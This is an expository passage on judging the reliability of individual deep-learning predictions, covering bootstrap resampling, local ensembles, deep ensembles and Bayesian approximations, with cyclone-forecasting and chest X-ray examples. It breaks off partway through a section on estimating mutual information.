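# Resampling and local ensembles for judging the reliability of deep learning predictions

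## What makes a single prediction unreliable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The trained network returns an answer for every input, even when the examples don't determine what the answer should be. Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that tries to identify which answers can be trusted. One of its tools is a reliability score, a number attached to a single prediction that is higher when the prediction deserves less trust. Some scores estimate how much the prediction would change if the training data had been a different random sample, while others estimate how much it would change across models with slightly different weights that fit the same data equally well.

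Weather forecasting provides an unusually well-controlled example. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained copies of FourCastNet, a network that forecasts the global atmosphere a few hours at a time, on records from 1979 to 2015. For some copies, they deleted every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For others, they deleted the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They tested the copies on Hurricane Lee, which strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023 and became a Category 5 storm. With strong storms in the training data, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Without strong storms, Lee weakened at first in every forecast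 and then stayed near Category 3, with the model "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Both sets of copies scored about the same on global weather as a whole.

This would hardly have shown up in the average test error. An average weights each group of cases by its size, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of only about 0.5% for the share of grid points that cyclones fill in global simulations. A classifier that got every case in a group of that size wrong would lose half a percentage point of accuracy. The paper also compares two newer models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. Their global scores differed by about 1%, but the gap was 3 to 5 percentage points wider around cyclones.

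The FourCastNet model trained without strong storms was deliberately deprived of data, and the field has since advanced. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system, WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a dedicated cyclone database to the training data. The paper reports better intensity forecasts than those of specialised regional models. So better data and training could remove at least part of the older models' error on intense storms.

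A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether a prediction is correct. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, on 864 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The model answered "no" every time, so it was right exactly half the time, but its mean confidence was 97.6%.

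### Causes of a wrong prediction

It helps to begin with the part of the error that nobody can remove. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write the expected loss of a predictor at an input $x$ as

$$T(x) = A(x) + E(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the expected loss of the best possible predictor, one that has the true probabilities, and $E(x)$ is the excess, or regret. $A(x)$ comes from noise in the outcome: two patients with identical records can fare differently, and some labels are simply wrong. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, every data set contains some of this noise, and retraining from new initial weights should leave its estimated size unchanged. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right prediction that more data or a better model could remove, so it concerns $E(x)$. The remaining causes all feed into it.

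One is the accident of which examples ended up in the training set. Another sample of the same size from the same population would give somewhat different weights and different predictions. This is data variability, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Training randomness is the variation that remains when the data stay fixed and only the random seed changes, the number that determines the initial weights and the order in which the examples arrive. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate the two with the law of total variance. For a training set $D$ and a seed $\gamma$,

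$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}[\hat y(x)] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y(x)\mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y(x)\mid D]\big).$$

The left-hand term of the sum is training randomness and the right-hand term is data variability. In the experiments of *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), training randomness dominated.

Seeds can matter this much because of underdetermination, meaning that models that fit the training data equally well disagree on an input. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in medical imaging. For each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network architectures, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Of these thousand networks, all but two were statistically indistinguishable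 in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases on which networks in the same group gave conflicting diagnoses, depending only on those starting weights, ranged from 1.2% (blood cells, one architecture) to 50% (breast ultrasound, another architecture). Underdetermination is broader than training randomness, because new seeds reveal only the models that the training procedure happens to reach, and other equally good models may exist that it never finds.

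Systematic bias is harder to detect because the networks can agree on the same wrong answer. Lockfisch and colleagues also found cases that all 50 networks got wrong in the same way. Jiménez and colleagues reproduced the effect on artificial data with a known answer. They fitted several networks to a curve with one steep, wiggly stretch, and the penalties that keep a fit simple smoothed out the wiggles in every network. The networks agreed there, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, and the misfit was wrongly counted as noise in the data.

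Finally, the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues created such a shift by withholding data from training, which made Hurricane Lee an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for the resulting model. Shift can coincide with any of the other causes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most of the collapsed-lung X-rays in a standard data set showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier did far worse on the patients without drains, who are untreated and in danger.

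### Two what-if questions

Apart from noise, one can study these causes by considering how training could have gone differently. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) covers the case where the training data had been different. Its method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), imitates retraining on redrawn data without actually retraining. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) covers the case where training had ended at another, equally good model. A local ensemble consists of the models reachable from one trained network by small weight changes that leave its training loss almost unchanged.

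A prediction can change with new data even when no other model fits the original data equally well, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a clinic estimates a patient's blood pressure by averaging five readings. Only one number minimises the squared error, so no other estimate is equally good, but five new readings would give a different average. Now suppose that in some training set every collapsed lung comes with a drain and every healthy lung without one. Patients redrawn from that set will show the same pattern, so refits from the same initial weights will arrive at the same model. But many other models would fit equally well, because a model could rely on the lung, the drain, or any mixture of the two.

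Some errors escape both resampling and local ensembles. A bias shared by all the models being compared does not make their predictions differ. Resampling also cannot add events missing from the data, so a sample drawn from a record without strong cyclones will contain none. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on that record from different seeds, and all five failed on Lee. They did not test RUE or local ensembles, so it is unknown whether either would have flagged the forecast. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, which seems right.

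### The mathematical tools

In the example of the lung and the drain, let $x_1 = 1$ if the X-ray shows the collapse itself, $x_2 = 1$ if it shows a drain, and let the model be $\hat y(x,\theta) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. The training set has 100 patients with both features and label 1, and any number of patients with neither feature and label 0.

The loss measures how badly the weights $\theta$ fit the training examples, usually as a sum over examples:

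$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i, \hat y(x_i,\theta)\big).$$

With half the squared error as $\ell$, this comes to $50\,(1-\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly.

The gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights, $g(x) = \nabla_\theta\, \hat y(x,\theta)$, gives how fast the prediction changes as each weight changes. A small weight change $\Delta$ moves the prediction by about $g(x)^\top \Delta$. Here $g(x)$ is $(x_1, x_2)$.

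The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $H_{jk} = \partial^2 L/\partial\theta_j\partial\theta_k$. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the example, all four entries equal 100.

An eigenvector $\xi$ of the Hessian $H$ is a direction that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor, so $H\xi = \lambda\xi$. Moving a distance $t$ from a minimum of the loss along a unit-length $\xi$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$. In the example, one eigenvector is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 200, and the loss climbs steeply along it. The other is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which trades reliance on the lung against reliance on the drain. Its eigenvalue is 0, and it is called a flat direction because the training loss hardly changes along it.

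Suppose one new patient has a collapsed lung and a drain. The prediction gradient is then $g = (1,1)$, which has no component along the flat direction, so all the perfect models agree. A second patient has a collapsed lung but no drain, so $g = (1,0)$, which has a component of about 0.71 along the flat direction. The prediction for this patient can take any value without increasing the training loss. The score of Madras and colleagues is based on this overlap between the prediction gradient and the flat directions.

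Two more formulas serve for judging scores and forecasts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score $s$ ranks a random bad case above a random good one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{bad}}) > s(x_{\text{good}})\big).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. "Bad" can mean wrongly predicted, out-of-distribution or, for a diagnostic model, diseased. In the diagnostic sense, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) quotes an AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with chest drains and 0.77 on images without. The gap can be smaller. On the same image collection, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a newer model.

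Negative log likelihood (NLL) penalises predicted probabilities that give little weight to what happened:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A lower sum is better. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that gave it 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase it greatly.

### The standard comparators

Researchers usually measure new reliability scores against four established methods.

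A deep ensemble is several networks of one architecture trained on the same data from different random seeds. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default and averages their predicted probabilities, $p(y\mid x) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_{\theta_m}(y\mid x)$. For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the combined forecast is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the spread of the $\mu_m$ around their average. This spread serves as the epistemic part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on a bootstrap sample, a data set of the original size drawn from it with replacement, but such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and performance fell. Jiménez and colleagues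 show that, because every network trains on the full data set, the spread reflects training randomness but not data variability.

Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and SWAG are Bayesian methods. They approximate the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the data, and average predictions over it.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Ordinarily engineers turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, pass the same input through the network $T$ times, and take the mean and variance of the outputs:

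$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat y(x)] \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat y_t(x)^2 - \Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat y_t(x)\Big)^2,$$

with $\tau^{-1}$ a constant for the noise. They tried this on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and asked for a value far beyond the training period. Standard dropout gave an absurd answer with no hint of doubt. Monte Carlo dropout's answer was absurd too, but its error band was wide.

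The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian on the trained weights $\hat\theta$, with the inverse Hessian as covariance: $p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat\theta, H^{-1})$. The reasoning is that common losses, with a penalty on large weights, equal the negative logarithm of a posterior up to a constant, and near its minimum the loss looks like a quadratic bowl. To first order the variance of a prediction is then

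$$g(x)^\top H^{-1} g(x) = \sum_j \frac{(\xi_j^\top g(x))^2}{\lambda_j},$$

so directions in which the loss is nearly flat contribute most. The Hessian has as many rows as the network has weights, which rules out storing it whole for large networks. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, review the cheaper versions. Some keep only the diagonal, and some treat only the last layer as uncertain.

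SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) gets its Gaussian from the movement of training itself. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and keep training at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights wander among good solutions and do not settle. They record the running average of the weights, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$, the variance of each weight, and the last $K$ deviations from the average. From these they form

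$$\mathcal N\big(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac12(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the separate variances and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$, built from the $K$ deviations, captures how weights move together. Prediction means drawing several sets of weights from this distribution and averaging their outputs.

### Methods applied after training

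These methods differ in what they require of the model's training. A deep ensemble needs several training runs. Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout, and many networks are trained without it. SWAG can start from any trained network but has to continue its training. The Laplace approximation, RUE and local ensembles don't change the weights, so an auditor can apply them to a deployed model that someone else trained. The auditor still needs the training data, or similar data, because the Hessian is calculated from the loss on the training data.

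A method that works from one trained network is also limited in what it can find, because separate training runs may end in quite different regions of weight space, and the gradient and Hessian at one set of weights describe only the region immediately around it.

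## Retraining on resampled data

The bootstrap, a procedure from classical statistics, estimates how much a prediction would change if the training data had been drawn again. Because those other data sets were never collected, it treats the existing training set as a stand-in for the population. The analyst draws new data sets from it, trains a model on each, and measures how much the predictions differ.

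For a network with $n$ training examples, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random weight $w_i$ for every example. In the ordinary bootstrap, $w_i$ is the number of times that example $i$ comes up in $n$ draws with replacement, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or more.
2. Train a network on the weighted loss $L_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell\big(y_i, \hat y(x_i,\theta)\big)$.
3. Record its prediction $\hat y_b(x)$ for the input of interest.
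4. Repeat this $B$ times and take the standard deviation of the predictions as the reliability score:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^B \big(\hat y_b(x) - \bar y(x)\big)^2}, \qquad \bar y(x) = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B \hat y_b(x).$$

For a classifier, the predicted probability of a class takes the place of $\hat y$.

We can check the bootstrap on the clinic's average of five blood-pressure readings, because the standard error of a mean has a known formula. If the readings are 120, 124, 128, 132 and 136, their average is 128. One resample might be 120, 120, 124, 128 and 136, which averages 125.6. Across all possible resamples, the averages have a standard deviation of about 2.5, compared with a textbook standard error of 2.8. The bootstrap estimate is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is about 0.89 for five readings and almost 1 for five thousand.

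### Weights, seeds and the number of refits

The probability that all $n$ draws miss a given example is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e \approx 0.368$ as $n$ grows. An ordinary bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples. With 50,000 training examples, it would include about 31,600, some several times, and omit the other 18,400.

Continuous random weights keep every data point in the training set because no weight is exactly zero. The usual method is to draw $n$ numbers from an exponential distribution, divide them by their total and multiply by $n$, which gives $n$ times a draw from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (2018) gives the mean of each weight as 1 and the variance as $(n-1)/(n+1)$. The counts in the ordinary bootstrap (multinomial weights) have mean 1 and variance $1-1/n$, so in large samples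 the two schemes perturb the data by about the same amount. Newton, Polson and Xu (2018), in *Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap for Scalable Bayes*, retrain models under random weights of this kind and treat the results as approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior. Deep learning is one of their examples.

Smooth weights are less useful when the model is very flexible. If some setting of the network's parameters fits every example perfectly, it minimises the weighted loss under any positive weights, so reweighting does not push training away from it. Something similar seems to happen with random forests, which average many decision trees. According to *Improving the Predictive Performance of Bootstrap Aggregating by Dirichlet Resampling* (2026), in large samples a forest built with these weights is almost indistinguishable from one built without bootstrapping. Leaving examples out is probably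 safer for a network that can memorise its training set.

Subsampling trains each network on $m$ of the $n$ examples, drawn without replacement. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) contrasts this with keeping or dropping each example independently, which gives subsets of varying size. How to interpret the spread in the networks' predictions depends on the subset size. For a simple average, multiplying the variance across subsamples by $m/(n-m)$ gives the variance of an estimate from the full data. This factor is 1 when each subsample holds half the examples and 9 when it holds nine tenths.

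The jackknife takes this to the limit by leaving out one example at a time. With $\hat y_{(-i)}(x)$ the prediction of the model trained without example $i$, and $\bar y_{(\cdot)}(x)$ the average of these predictions, the variance estimate is

$$v_{\text{jack}}(x) = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat y_{(-i)}(x) - \bar y_{(\cdot)}(x)\big)^2.$$

For the clinic, the five leave-one-out averages are 130, 129, 128, 127 and 126, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.8, which matches the textbook value. For a network with 50,000 training examples, the jackknife would take 50,000 training runs, and training randomness is a worse problem than the computation. Removing one example usually moves a prediction very little, so the formula adds up all 50,000 shifts, but this also adds up the randomness from each run. If a new seed for each run contributes a variance of $v$ to the predictions, the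 bootstrap estimate rises by $v$ and the jackknife estimate by about $nv$. The jackknife is practical for networks only when influence functions replace the retraining.

All these schemes assume that the examples are independent. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025), the training data were successive snapshots from simulations of moving atoms, which were not independent. The bootstrap ensemble was overconfident, and the paper gives the overlap between snapshots as the likely reason. This is plausible because a single example is absent from about 37% of bootstrap samples, but ten near-copies are all absent from only about $e^{-10}$ of them, or 1 in 22,000. The remedy is to resample whole independent units, such as simulation runs, patients or storms.

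If every refit uses a new random seed, the spread of the predictions combines data variability with training randomness. That combined spread may be enough for a user who only wants to know whether to trust a prediction. Someone deciding whether to collect more data will want to measure data variability alone, but training randomness can easily hide it, since training randomness dominated in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*.

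Fixing the seed helps only partly, because a small change in the data can still send training from the same initial weights towards a different solution. Averaging over seeds is cleaner. If $m$ networks with different seeds are trained on each resampled data set, their average keeps all the data variability but only $1/m$ of the training randomness. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that this multiplies the number of training runs, so 100 resamples with five seeds each would take 500, and that the two kinds of variation depend on each other. The paper proposes a substitute that needs as few as four training runs.

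The number of refits $B$ limits the precision of the score. If the refitted predictions are roughly normally distributed, the relative error of their standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(B-1)}$, which is 35% for five refits, 24% for ten and 7% for a hundred. If the true spread is 20% larger at one input than at another, and the errors at the two inputs are independent, the inputs will be ranked wrongly about 30% of the time with ten refits and about 4% of the time with a hundred. Ten refits are enough to tell a very unstable prediction from a stable one, but not to make fine distinctions.

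### The loss of accuracy

Bootstrapping was an obvious way to build ensembles of networks, but it has a poor record. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their deep ensembles did worse with it. They explained that resampling helps when a learner would otherwise produce the same model every time, but networks trained from different seeds already differ, so resampling leaves out training examples to add variety the ensemble doesn't need.

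Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) later found similar results in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, which compared ordinary and bootstrapped ensembles on seven combinations of data set and architecture, covering photographs, film reviews and retinal scans. The bootstrapped ensemble was less accurate in all seven. The gap was smallest on film reviews (86.9% against 87.2%) and largest for one architecture on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes (77.1% against 79.3%). On the retinal scans, the bootstrapped ensemble scored 89.4%, no better than the 89.5% of a single network trained on all the data.

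Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether bootstrapped ensembles perform poorly because each resample leaves out some training examples. Even after adjusting for the share of unique examples, they found no benefit over simpler baselines. They concluded that the value of randomising the data is in question for deep learning.

Counting distinct examples may understate the precision lost by resampling. Over repeated draws of both the data and the bootstrap weights, a bootstrapped simple average has about twice the variance of the plain one. This makes it about as noisy as an average of half the data, although it includes 63% of the examples. The same holds for Dirichlet weights, which include every example, so uneven weighting reduces precision even when no data are left out. It also matters which examples lose weight. *Evaluating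 Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) discusses an account by Grandvalet, in which bootstrapping evens out the influence of the training examples. This improves predictions when the most influential examples are misleading outliers and harms them when those examples are informative.

The spread may still be useful as a reliability score. An analyst can take the prediction from a network trained on all the data and use the refits only to measure the spread. Leaving out training examples makes the refits less accurate, but it also makes their spread informative. If a prediction depends on one unusual training example, more than a third of the refits will lack that example, and their predictions should differ from the rest.

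### Judging several predictions together

In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) objected that Nixon and colleagues had used small ensembles and problems with little noise, and had judged each prediction separately.

A coin drawn at random from a box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails illustrates the last objection. The chance of heads on the first toss is 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. But two tosses of the drawn coin always agree, while two tosses of a fair coin agree only half the time. A test must therefore score joint predictions, rather than single ones, to distinguish uncertainty about the coin from chance in the toss. Disagreement among an ensemble's members represents the first kind of uncertainty, so tests that score single predictions may miss most of the ensemble's value.

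Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three ensembles. The members of the first differed only in their random seeds. In the second, each member also had a prior function, a random network with fixed parameters whose output is added to the member's own. The third combined prior functions with bootstrapping, usually by giving each example a weight of 0 or 2, chosen by a fair coin toss.

They began with linear regression, where exact answers are available. The loss there has a single lowest point, so an ensemble that relies on seeds alone collapses to one model and shows no spread, however few the data. A large ensemble with prior functions and bootstrapping can match the exact Bayesian posterior. (Bootstrapping here means adding fresh noise to the training targets, with the same variance as the real noise.) For an ensemble with prior functions alone, as long as its average is right, they derived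 a lower bound on the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the exact posterior and the ensemble:

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^d \ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of examples, $\gamma_i$ is the signal-to-noise ratio along the $i$-th of $d$ directions in the input space, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average of these ratios. The bound is zero when the ratios are equal and grows as they become more unequal. So bootstrapping can help most when some kinds of input are much noisier than others, and uniformly high noise is not enough.

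The experiments with networks largely followed this pattern. On artificial classification problems with 100-dimensional inputs, no ensemble was distinguishable from a single network when predictions were scored one at a time. Prior functions clearly improved joint predictions. Bootstrapping gave no further improvement when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it did help when they used the same settings for all problems. When they made the noise uneven by flipping a quarter of the labels in one class, bootstrapping improved joint predictions even after tuning, but still not single predictions.

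On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, bootstrapping did not help when the labels were clean, and dropping half the examples made ten-member ensembles worse at both single and joint predictions. The researchers then mislabeled a quarter of the images in five of the classes, using labels from the other five. With these wrong labels, ensembles that dropped 10% or 25% of the examples did better on joint predictions, and those that dropped 10% also did better on single predictions.

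These gains came from much milder resampling than the ordinary bootstrap, so they don't show that the bootstrap works well. Dropping 10% of the examples and scaling up the rest gives weights with a variance of 1/9, compared with about 1 for the bootstrap. As with subsampling, the spread across such networks understates the data variability about threefold unless it is rescaled. The experiments show that mild resampling can improve an ensemble when the noise is uneven, but they don't test whether the spread is the right size.

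### Repeating only the end of training

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) aim to get the size of the uncertainty estimate right in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*. Their method keeps an ordinary deep ensemble for the prediction, so it loses no accuracy, and estimates the data variability separately. It applies to numerical predictions, where each network $i$ outputs a mean $\hat f_i(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma_i^2(x)$.

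For each of the $M$ networks, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the network on the real data, and save a copy of its state when a fraction $r$ of the training is still to come.
2. Simulate a new target for every training input from a normal distribution with mean $\hat f_i(x)$ and variance $\hat\sigma_i^2(x)$.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last part of the training on the new targets. This yields a second network, $\tilde f_i$.

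The differences between the two versions of each network estimate the data variability, and the differences between the original networks estimate the training randomness:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}(x) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\big(\tilde f_i(x)-\hat f_i(x)\big)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^M\big(\hat f_i(x)-\hat f_*(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat f_*$ is the ensemble average. The confidence interval for the true function value is

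$$\hat f_*(x) \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}(x) + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}(x)/M},$$

with $t$ taken from the Student distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. Averaging over $M$ networks shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone, since all the networks learned from the same data.

The late restart separates the two sources. Networks that start from different initial weights end in different minima of the loss. New targets deform the loss surface slightly, and a network that resumes near the end of its training will probably settle in the deformed version of the minimum it was already approaching. With $r = 0.3$, the extra training adds 30% to the ensemble's training computation, and each prediction takes twice as many passes through a network.

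This is a parametric bootstrap, which keeps every input in the training set and simulates new outcomes from a fitted model instead of redrawing examples. In a medical dataset, for example, the patients stay the same and only their outcomes change, so the method leaves out the variation that comes from which patients happened to be in the sample.

To check whether the intervals contained the true values, Sluijterman and colleagues simulated data from known functions. They fitted a random forest to each of eight standard data sets and treated it as the true function, then fitted a second forest to set the noise level. They simulated 100 new data sets from each pair of forests, trained ensembles of five networks on each one, and counted how often an 80% interval contained the true value for each test input. They also tried the naive bootstrap. The table gives the typical prediction error in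 the units of each data set, followed by the typical difference between actual coverage and 80%, in percentage points (the square root of the published score).

| Simulated data | Error, deep ensemble | Error, naive bootstrap | Coverage gap, new method | Coverage gap, deep ensemble | Coverage gap, naive bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.92 | 4.03 | 28 | 33 | 42 |
| Concrete | 10.4 | 12.5 | 16 | 29 | 57 |
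| Energy | 2.73 | 3.38 | 20 | 26 | 61 |
| Kin8nm | 0.22 | 0.29 | 9 | 8 | 79 |
| Naval | 0.013 | 0.018 | 14 | 19 | 77 |
| Power | 5.01 | 5.66 | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| Yacht | 3.26 | 3.86 | 33 | 37 | 47 |
| Wine | 0.65 | 0.68 | 9 | 16 | 29 |

The naive bootstrap had the larger error on all eight data sets, by 3% to 38%, and its intervals were far worse than those of either alternative. On Kin8nm, their coverage fell 79 percentage points short of the 80% target, so they almost never contained the true value.

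The naive bootstrap's poor coverage on the Concrete data is more likely due to intervals with the wrong centre than to narrow ones. Its intervals were wider on average than the deep ensemble's (7.9 against 6.4), yet their coverage was much worse. The rise in error from 10.4 to 12.5 corresponds to an additional error of about 6.9, well over the four units or so that the intervals extended on either side. If the centre is the problem, the same spread around a full-data ensemble's prediction might have given much better coverage, and the results in the table would reflect the quality of bootstrapped predictions more than that of bootstrapped spreads.

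The new method beat the deep ensemble on seven of the eight data sets and nearly matched it on the eighth. In a separate check on four of them, the sum of its two variance estimates was within 5% of the true total on three and 22% too high on the fourth. Even so, its intervals on the Boston data typically missed the intended coverage by 28 points. Sluijterman and colleagues attribute much of this to bias that all the networks share at some inputs. Strongly skewed noise, which violates the method's assumption of normal noise, widened the typical gap from 28 to 35 points.

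Another weakness is that the width of the interval depends on the retraining fraction, and theory doesn't determine what that fraction should be. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 made the intervals 30% wider. With a fraction of 0, the intervals would reflect no data variability, and with a fraction of 1, the estimate would also include training randomness. The researchers found that values between 0.2 and 0.4 worked well across their data sets. They also advise against using confidence intervals to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because the intervals' assumptions fail where training data are scarce.

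### One network in place of many

Another way to reduce the computation is to train a single network that takes the bootstrap weights as an additional input. *Neural Bootstrapper* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a network, NeuBoots, which can produce the prediction for any draw of the weights without further training.

A separate weight for each of 50,000 examples would be an unwieldy input, so NeuBoots divides the examples into $S$ blocks and gives every example in a block the same weight. $S$ equals the number of features that the network computes just before its final layer. Write $F(x)$ for those features, $M$ for the final layer and $\alpha = (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_S)$ for the block weights, which are $S$ times a draw from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. The prediction is

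$$g(x,\alpha) = M\big(F(x)\odot\alpha\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own block weight. With $u(i)$ as the block that contains example $i$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_{u(i)}\,\ell\big(y_i,\, g(x_i,\alpha)\big)\Big],$$

with a fresh $\alpha$ in every pass through the data. The weights thus appear twice, once in the loss, where they determine how much each block counts, and once inside the network, which can learn how its output should change in response. Dropout also multiplies features by random numbers, but those numbers have no counterpart in the loss.

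Prediction is fast because the features $F(x)$ don't depend on $\alpha$. The network computes them once and reruns only the final layer for each new draw of $\alpha$. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, NeuBoots made 100 sets of predictions in 1.9 seconds, while Monte Carlo dropout took 112 seconds.

Shin and colleagues tested how closely NeuBoots imitates the bootstrap by comparing it with 1,000 networks trained on separate bootstrap samples for a curve-fitting problem. The 95% bands from NeuBoots contained the true curve almost 95% of the time, comparable to the real bootstrap, while coverage for Monte Carlo dropout sometimes fell below 70%. The imitation was less close on a harder task, recognising rotated handwritten digits, where NeuBoots made fewer errors than the bootstrap. Its error rate with 25 draws was 14.5%, against 18.6% for 25 networks trained on bootstrap samples.

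The design of NeuBoots may partly explain the difference. Networks trained on separate samples can learn different features, whereas every draw of $\alpha$ in NeuBoots uses the same ones. If the training data don't determine which features to rely on, as with the lung and the drain, the score can reflect that uncertainty only to the extent that the final layer can represent it.

NeuBoots also did well at recognising unfamiliar inputs. In a test that mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with images of house numbers, it reached an AUROC of 0.973, compared with about 0.92 for deep ensembles and for Monte Carlo dropout. That figure reflects more than the bootstrap spread, because the detector was a logistic regression that combined four statistics of the outputs, and Shin and colleagues fitted it on examples of both kinds of image, including the kind it was meant to flag.

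*Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) uses the same grouped Dirichlet weights to train a network that generates samples from a Bayesian posterior. Both methods avoid repeated training runs, but they have to be built in from the start, so they cannot be applied to a network that is already trained.

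## How much uncertainty comes from the data and how much from the training run

Refitting a network on resampled data with a new seed each time mixes data variability with training randomness. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Anchit Jain and Stephen Bates measured the two separately for classifiers and found that training randomness was larger than data variability on all four of their data sets. The implications depend on whether the user relies on one network or on the average of several.

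### A bootstrap estimate of mutual information

Jain and Bates measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the right weights would reduce the uncertainty about the label. They measure uncertainty about the label by entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose one model gives a tumour a 90% chance of being malignant and another gives it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69, but each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The difference of about 0.37 is the mutual information. If both models gave 50%, the difference would be zero and all the uncertainty would count as noise.

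An exact calculation would average over the Bayesian posterior, which is out of reach for large networks. Jain and Bates use bootstrap refits in place of draws from the posterior. With $\hat p_b(x)$ as the class probabilities from refit $b$, their estimator is

$$I_b(x) = H\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B \hat p_b(x)\Big) - \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B H\big(\hat p_b(x)\big).$$

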